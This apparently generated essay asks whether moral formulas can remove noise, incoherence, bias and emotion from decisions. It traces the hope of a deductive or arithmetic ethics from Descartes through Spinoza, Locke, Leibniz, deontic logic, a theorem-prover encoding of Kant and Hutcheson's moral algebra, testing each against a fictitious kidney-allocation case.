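# Can moral formulas remove inconsistency, bias and emotion from decisions? The Cartesian dream of a science of morality

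## The question, and what Descartes hoped for from ethics

The Cartesian dream of a science of morality is the hope that people could settle moral questions by proof or calculation, so that everyone would have to accept the answers, as they do theorems. It is named after René Descartes (1596–1650), the French philosopher and mathematician who wanted to rebuild knowledge on foundations that no one could doubt. Philosophers have since expressed this hope in several forms. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral reasoning into computers, later revived it with the further promise that a computed judgement would be free of human inconsistency, bias and emotion. That promise conflates several different things, and one small decision is enough to show the differences between them.

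### One kidney, three patients

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and three patients who could use it (the case is fictitious). Arthur is 58, has waited six years and matches the donor on two tissue markers. Beth is 51, has waited four years and matches on five. Carla is 33, has waited two years and matches on four.

A committee could read the files, argue and vote on who gets the kidney. Or the hospital could award one point for each year of waiting, one for each matching marker, and four to any patient under forty. Arthur then has 8 points, Beth 9 and Carla 10, so Carla gets the kidney. This weighted rule is a *moral formula*, an explicit procedure that takes a description of a case and returns a moral verdict or ranking. Other moral formulas add up quantities such as *utility*, a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone or how strongly they prefer it. Still others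 are sets of *axioms*, principles that we accept without proof and use to derive further claims.

If the committee picks Carla on Monday and then, with the same files, picks Beth on Thursday, its judgement is noisy. *Noise* is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, between people or in one person at different times. Judgements or principles are *incoherent* when no one can consistently hold all of them together. For example, the members may prefer Arthur to Beth because he has waited longer, Beth to Carla because she is the better match, and Carla to Arthur because she is younger. No ranking fits these three preferences, even if the members repeat them without noise at every meeting.

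*Bias* is a systematic lean towards or away from something that should not count, as when the members mark down anyone without a steady job. *Emotion* means the feelings the case stirs up, such as pity for Carla's small children. Pity may tilt the vote, but it may also lead a member to ask who would look after the children, which nobody else had thought of. Whether the children's care should count is itself a moral question. So emotion, unlike the other three, is not an error by definition.

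The formula removes the noise, since the same numbers always give the same total, and it removes the committee's incoherence, since totals fall into a single order. But it ranks Carla first, Beth second and Arthur third, which overrules two of the committee's three comparisons. The order Carla, Arthur, Beth would have overruled only one, and the arithmetic doesn't show which comparison was mistaken.

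Bias can remain after all this. Suppose waiting time counts from the day a specialist puts a patient on the list, and patients in Arthur's district see a specialist three years late for reasons unconnected with their illness. The formula then gives each of them three points too few every time, without noise, contradiction or feeling. With those three points Arthur would have 11 and would get the kidney. A fair lottery has roughly the opposite fault, since it is free of bias and emotion but its results are pure noise. Removing emotion alone does not guarantee much either, because members who feel nothing about the patients can still read the files in a hurry and vote differently next week.

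Bias is also harder to find. The hospital can detect noise by submitting the same files twice and incoherence by logic, without anyone knowing the right answer. To detect bias, one must already know what should count, such as whether four points for youth is a fair weight or a bias against the old. Arthur and Beth can accept every sum and still ask why being under forty is worth four years of waiting. A conclusion is *incontrovertible* if no one who understands the reasoning can rationally reject it, and the hospital's verdict could be incontrovertible only if its weights were too. The most ambitious form of the Cartesian dream is that moral starting points could also have the certainty of geometry.

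### The tree of philosophy

Descartes came closest to describing the dream in an early work, *A Discourse on Method* (1637). He recalled how geometers reach their hardest conclusions through long chains of simple steps, which had led him to imagine that everything humans can know is connected in the same way. Nothing would then be too remote to discover, so long as one accepted nothing false and kept to the order in which one truth follows from another. He did not exclude ethics, but he did not mention it there either. He went on to try the method on geometry and algebra, and said that he must establish the principles of philosophy before taking it much further.

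Ten years later, Descartes explained where ethics belongs in philosophy in a preface for the French translation of the *Principles*, which appears in *Selections from the Principles of Philosophy*. He compared philosophy to a tree, with metaphysics as the root, physics as the trunk, and the other sciences as branches, mainly medicine, mechanics and ethics. By ethics he meant the highest and most perfect kind, which presupposes complete knowledge of the other sciences and is "the last degree of wisdom". Because people gather fruit from the ends of branches, he reasoned that the main benefit of philosophy comes from the parts that one can learn only last.

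The same preface contains much of what later writers needed for a science of morality. Descartes required first principles to be so clear that an attentive mind cannot doubt them, and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick later applied a Cartesian test of this kind to the first principles of morality. Descartes also promised that the truths in his book would "take away all ground of dispute" and incline people towards harmony, while he suspected that the quarrels of university philosophers were the main cause of the religious conflicts of his time.

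These truths, however, belong to metaphysics and physics. In the preface, Descartes lists ethics among the subjects he had still to treat, after minerals, plants, animals and human beings. Unlike geometry, this ethics would have to wait for experiments, and he added that they would cost more than a private person could pay. He thought he would probably have to study for his own instruction and leave the rest undone.

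He never wrote it, and Kambouchner and Rouquayrol, in *Descartes' Ethics*, doubt that he would have even with a longer life. They quote a 1647 letter in which he said he kept his thoughts on morals to himself because malicious people found no better pretext for slander, and because only sovereigns, or those they authorise, should regulate other people's conduct.

### A morality for the meantime

People have to act before the science is complete. In the *Discourse* Descartes compared himself to a man who has pulled down his house and needs somewhere to live while he rebuilds. He gave himself a provisional morality of "three or four maxims" to follow in the meantime.

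Descartes would obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion of his childhood, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the most sensible people around him. If a moderate opinion turned out to be wrong, he reasoned, he would at least be nearer the truth than if he had picked the wrong extreme. He would act firmly, and once he had adopted a doubtful opinion, he would follow it as steadily as if it were certain. He would try to master himself rather than fortune, because only our thoughts are wholly in our power. Finally, he would spend his life cultivating his reason. The count is probably vague because he gave this last resolution a special standing, describing it as the basis of the others.

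Descartes explained the maxim about firmness with the example of travellers lost in a forest. They should walk as straight as they can in one direction, even if they chose it purely by chance, rather than wander about or, worse, stay where they are. They will then probably end up somewhere better than the middle of a forest. He wrote that this principle freed him from the remorse of people who adopt a plan one day and drop it the next. In the terms of the kidney case, it reduces noise within one person but not between people, because two travellers can set off in opposite directions with equal resolve. It also gives neither of them a reason to think their direction is right.

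Descartes returned to these maxims in 1645, in letters to Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, his most searching correspondent on ethics. Kambouchner and Rouquayrol point out that he repeated the rules with one real change. He no longer appealed to other people's customs and opinions, but asked each person to use his own mind as well as he could to discover what to do. He told Elisabeth that virtue is a firm and constant resolution to carry out whatever reason recommends.

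Resolution without understanding was not enough, since it can lead people into evil that they take for good. So he gave her a short list of truths to keep ready, six by the count of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes*:

- God exists, and everything depends on him.
- The soul can exist apart from the body and is nobler than it.
- The universe is immense, and God did not make it for us alone.
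- Each person is part of a larger whole, whose interests come before his own.
- The passions make goods look greater than they are.
- Where proof is lacking, one may follow custom, after examining it.

These truths are meant to steady a person's judgement, not to serve as axioms from which a verdict follows. Someone could believe all six and still not know whether Arthur or Carla should get the kidney.

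Scholars disagree about whether the provisional morality was Descartes's final view. Donald Rutherford's *Descartes' Ethics*, an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that it was not. On his account, the maxims were meant to guide Descartes during the search for certainty, which he expected to end in knowledge of "true goods" that would reliably guide action. Kambouchner and Rouquayrol, whose entry has since replaced Rutherford's, hold that by 1645 the rules, with some adjustments, were no longer provisional. They think the code was imperfect only because it was incomplete, lacking, for instance, any account of the supreme good or of the passions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Joseph Cimakasky and Ronald Polansky take the provisional morality to be his final position, while John Marshall and Lisa Shapiro find real advances in the later writings.

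In the preface of 1647, two years after the letters to Elisabeth, Descartes still called the code an imperfect ethic, which a person may follow "so long as he does not know any better". This seems to count against the claim that the code was final. But the letters make it hard to treat the maxims as temporary rules that he later dropped. He kept the firmness and the self-mastery, though he relied much less on custom. None of the competing readings attributes to him a procedure for deciding cases.

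### Certain enough to act on

Near the end of the *Principles* (part IV, section 205), Descartes distinguished moral certainty from absolute certainty. *Moral certainty* is sufficient for the conduct of life, although a morally certain belief could still be false, given the absolute power of God. For example, people who have never visited Rome do not doubt that it is a city in Italy, though everyone who told them so might have been deceived. Similarly, someone who deciphers a letter by replacing each character with the next in the alphabet, and finds Latin words, will not doubt that he has the meaning, though the writer could have used another cipher. Absolute certainty requires that the thing could not possibly be otherwise, and Descartes gave mathematical demonstrations as an example.

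In "moral certainty", "moral" means "for practical purposes", and neither example concerns right and wrong. Descartes used the term to defend his physics, which he thought was at least morally certain, and perhaps more than that.

On the common reading of Descartes, a judgement about what to do in a particular case can have no more than moral certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons. First, Descartes thought that clear and distinct perceptions can take weeks or months to reach, by which time the chance to act has gone. Second, even with unlimited time, people would have to rely on their senses for the facts and on imagination for the consequences, and Descartes regarded both as obscure and confused. A judgement of the form "I ought to do this, here" may therefore be true and well supported, and God would know whether it was true, but a finite mind can never know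 it in the strict sense.

A contextualist could reply that the standard for "knowing" shifts between metaphysics and daily life, much as the meaning of "here" shifts with the speaker. In the encyclopedia, Saja Parvizian finds it incredible that such judgements could ever meet the standard of the *Meditations*, the work in which Descartes took doubt furthest, but a contextualist need not claim that they do. The two sides differ more over what to call knowledge than over how sure anyone can be.

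A formula cannot give an incontrovertible verdict if the description of the case is open to doubt, however certain its principles are. Even if someone proved the hospital's weights beyond all doubt, the verdict would still depend on whether the laboratory had typed Carla's tissue correctly and whether a clerk had entered the right date for Arthur.

### Passions to govern, not remove

Descartes did not want to remove emotion from judgement either. He defined a passion, in the strict sense, as a feeling in the soul that movements in the body cause and sustain, and he counted six simple ones: wonder, love, hatred, desire, joy and sadness. In 1646 he wrote that without the passions the soul would have no reason to stay joined to its body for a single moment. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), his last major work, he concluded that they are "all good in their nature" (article 211, trans. Kambouchner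 and Rouquayrol) and that we need avoid only their misuse or excess. He thought their function was to dispose us to want what is useful to us.

Because the passions exaggerate, the soul needs to govern them. On Kambouchner and Rouquayrol's reading, it cannot do this by direct command. It has to set other thoughts and images against the passion, and its proper weapons are "firm and determinate judgments" about good and evil. Descartes even rooted his chief virtue, which he called generosity, in a passion. It begins as a feeling of justified self-esteem, which comes from knowing that nothing truly belongs to us except our free will and from resolving to use it well, and it becomes a virtue once it is a habit.

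Commentators disagree about how far a passion can inform a judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most think that passions represent goods and harms, and some think they can do so accurately once reason regulates them. Shoshana Brassfield argues that for Descartes passions only strengthen and prolong thoughts, so reason alone should guide us and we should suspend judgement while a passion moves us. Brassfield's reading brings Descartes closer to the machine ethicists, but even on this reading he still finds a use for the passions.

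### The dream and its namesake

Descartes supplied geometry as a model, a test for first principles and the hope that clear truths would end disputes. Others applied these to morals. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and John Locke proposed that ethics could have proofs, and much later Michael and Susan Anderson programmed moral principles into machines. Kambouchner and Rouquayrol conclude that Descartes himself, however, thought most of our duties too obvious to dwell on and the situations of life too numerous to study, and that he gave the right use of free will much higher priority than any rules for defining what is good.

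In article 170 of the *Passions*, Descartes wrote that people who hesitate from too great a desire to do well should get used to believing that one always does one's duty in doing what one judges best, "even though one may judge very badly". By that standard, two hospital committees could weigh the same three files with equal care, give the kidney to different patients, and both have done their duty. The standard doesn't settle which patient should have had the kidney, which is what people want from a moral formula.

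## Morality as a system of proofs

In the fifty years after Descartes died, Baruch Spinoza, John Locke and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each claimed that people could prove moral conclusions as they prove theorems. The idea is attractive because people's votes, tempers and incomes don't affect whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. If ethics had such proofs, anyone who rejected a moral conclusion would have to point to a false premise or a faulty step. But a proof's conclusion is only as certain as its premises, so a deductive ethics needs moral premises that are as hard to reject as its logic.

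### One proposition of Spinoza's

Spinoza's *Ethics* appeared in 1677, shortly after his death. It follows the form of Euclid's geometry, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions, and each proof cites the earlier items it relies on. In the preface to part III, Spinoza promised to treat human actions and appetites as if they were "lines, planes, and solids" (trans. R. H. M. Elwes).

Proposition 20 of part IV is a convenient one to trace back, because it concerns virtue and its proof is short. According to it, the more a person strives, and is able, to preserve his own being, the more virtue he has. The main line of support runs down to the first axiom of the book:

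- Proposition IV.20 relies on a definition that equates virtue with power, and on III.7, by which each thing's striving to persist is its very essence.
- Proposition III.7 relies on III.6: each thing, as far as it can by its own power, strives to persist in its being.
- Proposition III.6 relies on III.4, that only an outside cause can destroy a thing, and on a corollary in part I, that individual things are ways in which God's nature expresses itself.
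- The corollary relies on I.15, that whatever exists is in God.
- Proposition I.15 relies, among other things, on the first axiom: whatever exists is either in itself or in something else.

The axiom is hard to deny, since it seems to leave no third option, but it contributes almost nothing moral. The word "virtue" enters only at the top of the proof, through the definition. Someone who thinks that virtue can require a person to give up his life may accept every step and reply that Spinoza has proved something about power rather than virtue. Proposition III.4 is also less secure than the axiom. Spinoza called it self-evident because a thing's definition affirms what the thing is and cannot also deny it. Suicide looks like a counterexample, so he had to argue that outside causes overcome people who kill themselves.

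Spinoza's ethics went beyond self-preservation. Later in part IV, he argued that people who follow virtue want for others the good they want for themselves, and that their highest good, the knowledge of God, is one that everybody can have equally. This is an elegant way to avoid conflict, but it does not apply to a donor kidney, which only one of Arthur, Beth and Carla can have.

### Locke's demonstration

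Locke had a different idea of proof. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, which first appeared in 1690, he placed morality among "the Sciences capable of Demonstration", but he did not want to deduce it from a few grand axioms. Philosophy Pages' *A Guide to Locke's Essay* points out that he thought this procedure neither effective nor intellectually sound. Colman (1973), in *The Moral Epistemology of John Locke*, explains that for Locke the mind sometimes sees at once whether two ideas agree or disagree. When it can't, it looks for intermediate ideas and arranges them in a chain so that it can see each link directly.

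Locke had a good reason to think that morality suits this method better than physics does. People who study gold or hemlock can only observe what happens, because they do not know the inner constitution that produces the colour or the poison. A triangle has no hidden constitution, because the mind forms the idea itself and knows all that is in it. Locke thought the same was true of murder or theft. If it is true "in idea" that murder deserves death, he wrote (IV.iv.8), it is also true of any real action that fits the idea, and a moralist can establish it without checking how people live.

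Locke also offered a reason why nobody had yet done for ethics what Euclid did for geometry. Geometers can draw their ideas on paper, while moralists have only words, whose meanings vary from person to person. Moral ideas are also more complex, and dropping part of one halfway through an argument is like leaving an angle out of a heptagon. His remedy was to define each term as one exact collection of simple ideas. He had less hope of curing people's habit of adopting whatever opinions bring esteem, riches or power and then looking for arguments to support them.

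Locke's claim that morality can be demonstrated was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Myers (1992), in *John Locke on the Naturalness of Rights*, points out that Locke expected a right method to demonstrate only "a great part of Morality" and thought an impartial search would bring people only "nearer" to perfect demonstration.

The best known of his examples (IV.iii.18) is "Where there is no Property, there is no Injustice", which he thought as certain as anything in Euclid. Written out, the proof has four lines:

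1. Property is a right to something.
2. Injustice is the violation of such a right.
3. Where there is no property, there is no right of this kind.
4. Where there is no such right, there is nothing to violate, and so no injustice.

Anyone who accepts the definitions has to accept the conclusion, but the proof doesn't establish what should belong to whom. The hospital does Arthur an injustice if he has a right to the kidney, and the committee is trying to find out whether six years of waiting gives him that right. The certainty also depends on the very broad definition of property. If property means only possessions, as it does in everyday use, the sentence is false, because a court that knowingly jails an innocent beggar treats him unjustly even if he owns nothing.

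The Irish philosopher George Berkeley used one of Locke's own distinctions against him. Locke called a proposition trifling if it only repeats part of a definition, as "lead is a metal" does, and instructive if it states something that follows from an idea without being part of it. His example of an instructive proposition was that the external angle of a triangle is bigger than either of the opposite internal angles. A person can understand every word of this and still not see that it is true. Berkeley wrote in his notebooks that demonstrating morality seemed to require only making a dictionary and seeing which words included which. He added that Locke's moral examples were trifling by Locke's own rule. Colman finds it hard to see how Locke could have defended them.

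Colman thinks that Berkeley misjudged Locke's plan. Locke meant the dictionary to be the last stage of his science, after an account of why anyone is obliged at all. That account would rest on the ideas of a God of infinite power, goodness and wisdom and of human beings as rational creatures whom he made. In an unfinished manuscript, *Of Ethics in General*, Locke wrote that a moralist who defines the virtues without showing a lawgiver behind them teaches little more than "the skill how to speak properly".

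This answers the charge that Locke confused a definition with a duty, but it leaves his premises open to dispute. Someone may deny that God exists, or accept that he does and ask why making a creature gives him the right to command it. David Hume later made that question harder to avoid by pointing out the gap between "is" and "ought".

Colman sees another difficulty with the definitions. "Killing a person with malice aforethought" is a serviceable definition of murder, but malice is itself a moral notion that needs analysis. He argues that however far the analysis goes, it must end with a clause such as "other things being equal", and people need judgement to tell when other things are not equal. Unlike geometry, which needs closed definitions, moral talk needs open ones on his view. If he is right, Locke's remedy would damage the ideas it was supposed to fix.

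### The treatise Locke did not write

In 1692 Locke's friend William Molyneux, a Dublin writer on optics, asked him to write a treatise of morals "according to the mathematical method". Locke replied on 20 September that he had thought he saw that morality could be demonstrated, but was not sure he could do it himself. He wrote that not everyone could have demonstrated what Newton's book had shown to be demonstrable. He promised to spend his first free time on the subject. Their correspondence appears in the same volume as the *Memoirs of the Life of the Earl of Shaftesbury*.

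Molyneux asked Locke again in September and December 1693, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy*. Locke gave his fullest answer on 30 March 1696. He said he was still collecting material as it occurred to him, but after what he had claimed in the *Essay* he could not do the job carelessly, and he doubted that a man of his age and health should begin. He added that the Gospel contained "so perfect a body of ethics" that reason could be excused from the inquiry. He asked Molyneux not to take this for a lazy man's excuse, and said he would rather spend his remaining time on subjects he understood less well.

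These letters leave it unclear whether Locke had lost faith in the project, but he never withdrew his claim that morality could be demonstrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports J. B. Schneewind's view that Locke must have realised his moral theory was incoherent, because it combined a law that reason discovers with the doctrine that good and evil are pleasure and pain. Colman and Stephen Darwall reply that the two parts have different roles, since reason discovers the law and the prospect of pleasure or pain motivates people to obey it.

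Whatever Locke's private doubts, his appeal to the Gospel gave up an important advantage of proof, which was supposed to bind anyone who could follow it. Revelation guides only those who accept it as revelation. At least one admirer, the philosopher Catharine Trotter Cockburn, was not content with this, and in 1702 she told him in print that he had given the world "some right to exact" the work from him. He died two years later without writing it.

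### Leibniz and the abacus

Leibniz thought the trouble lay in the language of argument. He wanted a notation for all concepts and a method for calculating which sentences in it are true. In *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction*, Benzmüller (2017) quotes the passage in which two philosophers who disagree take up their pens, sit down at an abacus and say "Let us calculate". Leibniz wrote in a letter of 1677 that, with such a notation, people could reason in metaphysics and morals much as they do in geometry.

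In papers of 1679, Leibniz tried representing concepts as numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", which combines them, is their product, 6. "Every human is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. Locke's example would work the same way. If "right" is 5 and "violation" is 7, then "injustice" is 35, and anyone can check by division that injustice involves a right. The calculation would settle a dispute caused by a slip in reasoning, but not one between people who defined injustice using different concepts.

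In drafts on natural law from around 1671, Leibniz defined moral terms through possibility and necessity. An act is permitted if a good person can do it, forbidden if a good person cannot do it, and obligatory if a good person necessarily does it. Several moral rules then follow from the ordinary logic of necessity. Whatever is necessary is possible, so whatever is obligatory is permitted. If a good person cannot do something, that person necessarily refrains from it, so refraining from whatever is forbidden is obligatory.

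The content still has to come from Leibniz's description of the good person as someone who loves everyone as far as reason allows. Such a person loves all three patients, so two committee members can agree on every rule in the previous paragraph and still disagree about whether a good person would choose Arthur or Carla.

The universal notation does not exist yet either. Benzmüller describes modern logic as a growing zoo of competing systems, and considers Leibniz's unified vision further away than ever. He proposes using one expressive system, classical higher-order logic, to define the others and compare them by computer. Leibniz's two philosophers would then have to agree on a logic before they could calculate, and agreeing on one for "ought" has proved unexpectedly hard.

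### The logic of "ought"

*Deontic logic* is the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally made the first attempt to give it axioms in 1926. He wrote !A for "A ought to be", and he understood "A requires B" as "if A, then B ought to be". In words, his axioms were roughly these:

1. If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C.
2. If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires B and C together.
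3. A requires B exactly when it ought to be that, if A, then B.
4. There is something, U, that ought to be unconditionally.
5. U does not require its own opposite.

In 1939 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that these axioms, which look harmless, make !A equivalent to A, so that a thing ought to be the case exactly when it is the case. The argument depends on the logician's "if A, then B", which is false only when A is true and B is false. It also uses a consequence of axiom 1, that if something ought to be the case, so ought anything it implies. A short version of the proof has two halves.

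*Whatever is true ought to be.* By axiom 4, U ought to be. "If A, then A" is always true, so U implies it. By axiom 1, it therefore ought to be that if A, then A. By axiom 3, A then requires A, which means that if A is true, A ought to be.

*Whatever ought to be is true.* Suppose that A ought to be but is false. Then "if A, then not-U" is true, because A is false. By axiom 1, not-U ought to be. U then requires not-U, because a conditional with a true second part is true. Axiom 5 rules out U requiring not-U, so A cannot be false.

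Under these axioms, if Arthur does not get the kidney, he ought not to get it, and the committee can never make a mistake. Mally noticed that some of his theorems were strange, but he kept the axioms. Each axiom sounds reasonable on its own, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to recognise moral axioms by their obviousness.

In 1951 the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built a new system in which letters stand for kinds of act, such as theft, rather than statements. A kind of act is neither true nor false, so Menger's equivalence cannot be written in this system. Von Wright took permission as the basic concept and called an act obligatory if omitting it is not permitted. He assumed that "A or B" is permitted exactly when at least one of the two is, and that for any act either the act or its omission is permitted. The second assumption means that nobody can be obliged both to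 do something and not to do it.

Later logicians went back to statements and avoided Menger's result in another way. In what became the standard system, a statement is obligatory if it holds in every ideal alternative to the actual situation. An obligation passes from A to B only when A logically implies B, and it is no longer enough that A is false. Since the actual situation need not be ideal, the hospital can fail to do what it ought to do.

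Once it has failed, though, the standard system runs into trouble. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963 with a man who ought to help his neighbours, and four sentences about the hospital have the same form:

1. The hospital ought to give Carla the kidney.
2. It ought to be that, if the hospital gives Carla the kidney, it calls her in for surgery.
3. If the hospital does not give Carla the kidney, it ought not to call her in.
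4. The hospital does not give Carla the kidney.

Sentences 1 and 2 imply that the hospital ought to call Carla in, while 3 and 4 imply that it ought not to. The standard system does not allow conflicting obligations, so the four sentences contradict each other within it, even though they describe an ordinary situation in which a hospital has neglected one duty and still has others.

Rewording sentence 2 or 3 does not help much, because the new version follows from another sentence when it should add something. If sentence 3 becomes "it ought to be that, if the hospital does not give Carla the kidney, it does not call her in", the new version follows from sentence 1 alone, because Carla gets the kidney in every ideal alternative. If sentence 2 becomes "if the hospital gives Carla the kidney, it ought to call her in", the new version follows from sentence 4, which makes its first part false.

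Many logicians have therefore turned to *dyadic* deontic logic, in which an obligation always holds relative to a context. "B is obligatory given A" is written O{B|A}. Logicians still disagree about when such a conditional duty becomes unconditional. Anyone designing a moral formula for real use cannot ignore this question, because much of practical ethics is about what to do after somebody has done wrong.

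An older worry is that norms may not have a logic at all. In 1937 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen considered an argument like "Keep your promises; this is one of your promises; so keep it." The argument seems valid. But logicians usually call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and a command is neither true nor false. So either this argument is not valid, or validity has to be defined in terms of something other than truth.

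One response is to reason about statements that describe norms. "The hospital's rules give priority to children" is true or false. But a rulebook can contain conflicting rules, and the descriptions of both are then true. Another response is *input/output logic*, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000. It treats norms as rules that turn facts into obligations, whether or not those rules can be true. A moral realist, who thinks that "stealing is wrong" states a fact, can say that Jørgensen's dilemma affects only commands.

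Whether moral axioms can be true or are only rules affects whether moral proofs can reach incontrovertible conclusions. If the axioms can be true, someone still has to show that they are. If they are only rules, a person who does not accept them can agree that the derivation is valid and still be under no rational pressure to obey its conclusion.

### Kant's test in a theorem prover

Computers can now check such derivations. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) sets out to encode Immanuel Kant's universal law test in Isabelle. Users of this program write definitions and axioms, and the computer checks each step of a proof and sometimes finds the proof itself. Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could at the same time will as universal laws. For example, if everyone who needed money made false promises to repay, lenders would stop lending, and a false promise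 would no longer get anyone a loan.

Singh took an existing Isabelle version of a dyadic deontic logic and added about a hundred lines. The main definitions are:

- A *maxim* consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, such as "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money".
- A person *wills* a maxim if he does the act whenever the circumstances hold.
- A maxim is *effective* for a person if the goal comes about exactly when he wills it.
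- A maxim is *not universalizable* if it is not effective when everyone wills it.

The new axiom prohibits any well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. "Well-formed" excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast." Singh discovered that the axiom is inconsistent without this restriction, and nobody seems to have discussed it in the literature on Kant.

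The definitions follow the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who reads Kant's test as ruling out acts that would defeat their own purpose if everyone did them. On the older reading, the test rules out acts that would become impossible if everyone did them. That works for promises but not for killing, which remains possible however many people do it. On Korsgaard's reading, a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep fails the test, because if all mothers did so, she could not have counted on surviving her own childhood.

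Singh used a counterexample-finding program to confirm that the axiom does not already follow from the logic and that adding it causes no contradiction. The system also passed eight tests drawn from moral intuition and the literature, such as the requirement that obligations never conflict. An earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two of these tests, and the logic without the axiom passed none. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Singh developed the system using the same tests.

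The main examples are three verdicts. Lying is prohibited because a lie works only if someone believes it, and nobody would believe a statement if everyone made it falsely. Joking is permissible because a joke can amuse people who do not believe it. Lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim is also permissible. Korsgaard argues that the murderer conceals his purpose, so the maxim is really one of lying to a liar.

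These arguments are reasonable in English, but Isabelle checked something else. Singh's printed proof about lying includes the premises that the act is a lie and that universal lying destroys trust, but no step uses either. The steps use only the new axiom and the premises that give the maxim's make-up, that it is well-formed and that its circumstances hold, so they could equally be used to condemn an honest maxim.

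The problem seems to come from the definition of "well-formed". To say that the circumstances do not contain the act, Singh denies, for every possible situation, that if the circumstances hold then the person does the act. With the same "if" that ruined Mally's axioms, this denial means that the circumstances hold everywhere and the person never acts. Nobody then wills a well-formed maxim. The claim that every such maxim fails when everyone wills it is therefore true, but only because there is no counterexample, and the axiom prohibits them all.

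Taken literally, this would ban the joke as well, and the proof that joking is permissible could succeed only if its premises contradict each other. In the murderer case, according to a comment in the proof, the common-sense assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition and are not used. This doesn't show that Korsgaard is wrong or that Kant's test can't be encoded. Denying the conditional for at least one situation, instead of for all of them, would be closer to what Singh meant. But a theorem prover guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the premises as typed.

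Singh acknowledges that even with better definitions and a prover fast enough to be useful, a person would still have to supply the background facts, such as how trust works, and above all the maxim. If a man called John Doe builds his own name into a maxim of lying for money, the maxim passes the test, because so few people share the name. "When I am a man, I will marry a man" seems to fail, since universal practice would end sexual reproduction, but Kantians answer that the proper maxim is to marry the person one loves. Deciding which circumstances belong in the maxim takes moral and social understanding, and how a computer could do it is an open problem.

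The kidney case shows another limit of the test. One hospital might adopt the maxim of giving organs to whoever has waited longest, so that patients can rely on their place in the queue. Another might give them to the youngest patients, to gain the most years of life. Both policies would still achieve their goals if every hospital adopted them, so a correct encoding of the test would presumably permit both and would not decide between Arthur and Carla.

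In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson wrote three principles in logical form, on generalization, autonomy and utility, and used them to work out which factual claims would have to be true for an action to be ethical. People then have to check those claims by observation. Suppose that an ambulance driver wants to use the siren on routine trips to save time. Under the generalization principle, whether this is ethical depends on whether other drivers would still make way if every ambulance did the same. This approach keeps people from mistaking facts for moral principles and helps them see what evidence to look for.

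The three principles remain open to dispute, like any other axioms. The utility principle addresses the choice that the universal law test leaves open. Among the options that the other principles allow, it requires the one with the greatest total expected benefit. To apply it, the hospital would have to measure what the kidney is worth to Arthur, Beth and Carla on a single scale.

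## Morality as measurement and arithmetic

The idea of adding up moral quantities came almost a century after Descartes's *Discourse*. In 1725 the philosopher Francis Hutcheson published a book on beauty and virtue whose subtitle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, ended with the words "With an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". Arithmetic can compare degrees, which proofs do badly. Kant's universal law test might permit the hospital to favour either Arthur or Carla, whereas a sum would rank all three patients, provided that someone could supply the numbers.

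### Hutcheson's algebra

Hutcheson thought people have a moral sense, which gives them pleasure in kindness as a good ear gives them pleasure in harmony. He used arithmetic to work out which actions and people deserve more approval, but did not expect it to replace feeling. John Balguy, an English clergyman, objected in 1728 that virtue would then depend on instincts that God could have made differently. Hutcheson thought a benevolent God would not have given people a taste for cruelty.

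In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, Hutcheson compared actions by multiplying the amount of happiness each would produce by the number of people who would enjoy it. For him, the best action brings "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". He allowed the "Dignity, or moral Importance" of some people to make up for smaller numbers, but did not explain how much dignity equals how many people.

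He kept his algebra mainly for comparing the people who act. M is the amount of public good that someone produces, B is that person's benevolence, and A is the person's ability to do good:

M = B × A, and therefore B = M / A

Suppose a surgeon with an ability of 10 does 20 units of good. Her benevolence is 20 / 10 = 2. A hospital porter with an ability of 2 does 10 units of good, so his benevolence is 10 / 2 = 5. The porter does half as much good but shows two and a half times the benevolence. Hutcheson concluded from this that no bad luck can shut anyone out from heroic virtue, a conclusion he called most joyful.

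He also thought the formula was evidence for the moral sense. If people valued one another only for their usefulness, they would take no interest in ability, just as nobody likes a barren farm any better because it yields as much as it can.

The values 2 and 5 are meaningful only relative to each other. Hutcheson's own scale has a maximum of 1, which a person reaches by doing all the good in his power. If each unit of ability allows at most five units of good, the porter scores 1 and the surgeon 0.4.

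Self-interest complicates the sum. Hutcheson wrote S for self-love and I, which equals S × A, for the advantage that people seek for themselves. When self-love helps the good action along, M = (B + S) × A. When it gets in the way, M = (B − S) × A. Solving for benevolence gives:

- B = (M − I) / A, if self-interest helped
- B = (M + I) / A, if self-interest stood in the way

The surgeon's benevolence falls to 1.5 if she acted partly for a fee worth 5 units, and rises to 2.5 if she gave up 5 units for her patients. An unexpected fee changes nothing, because an advantage counts only if it motivated her. Anyone using the formula therefore has to know her motives as well as her results.

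Hutcheson applied the same algebra to evil. For a wrongdoer who was also after some advantage, he got H = (μ − I) / A, where H is hatred and μ is the amount of harm. In his modernised edition, *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (2011), Jonathan Bennett points out that this makes a man who murders a woman out of hatred less wicked if he also stood to inherit her money. Bennett calls this absurd and suspects that Hutcheson copied the rule from the one about benevolence without thinking about it.

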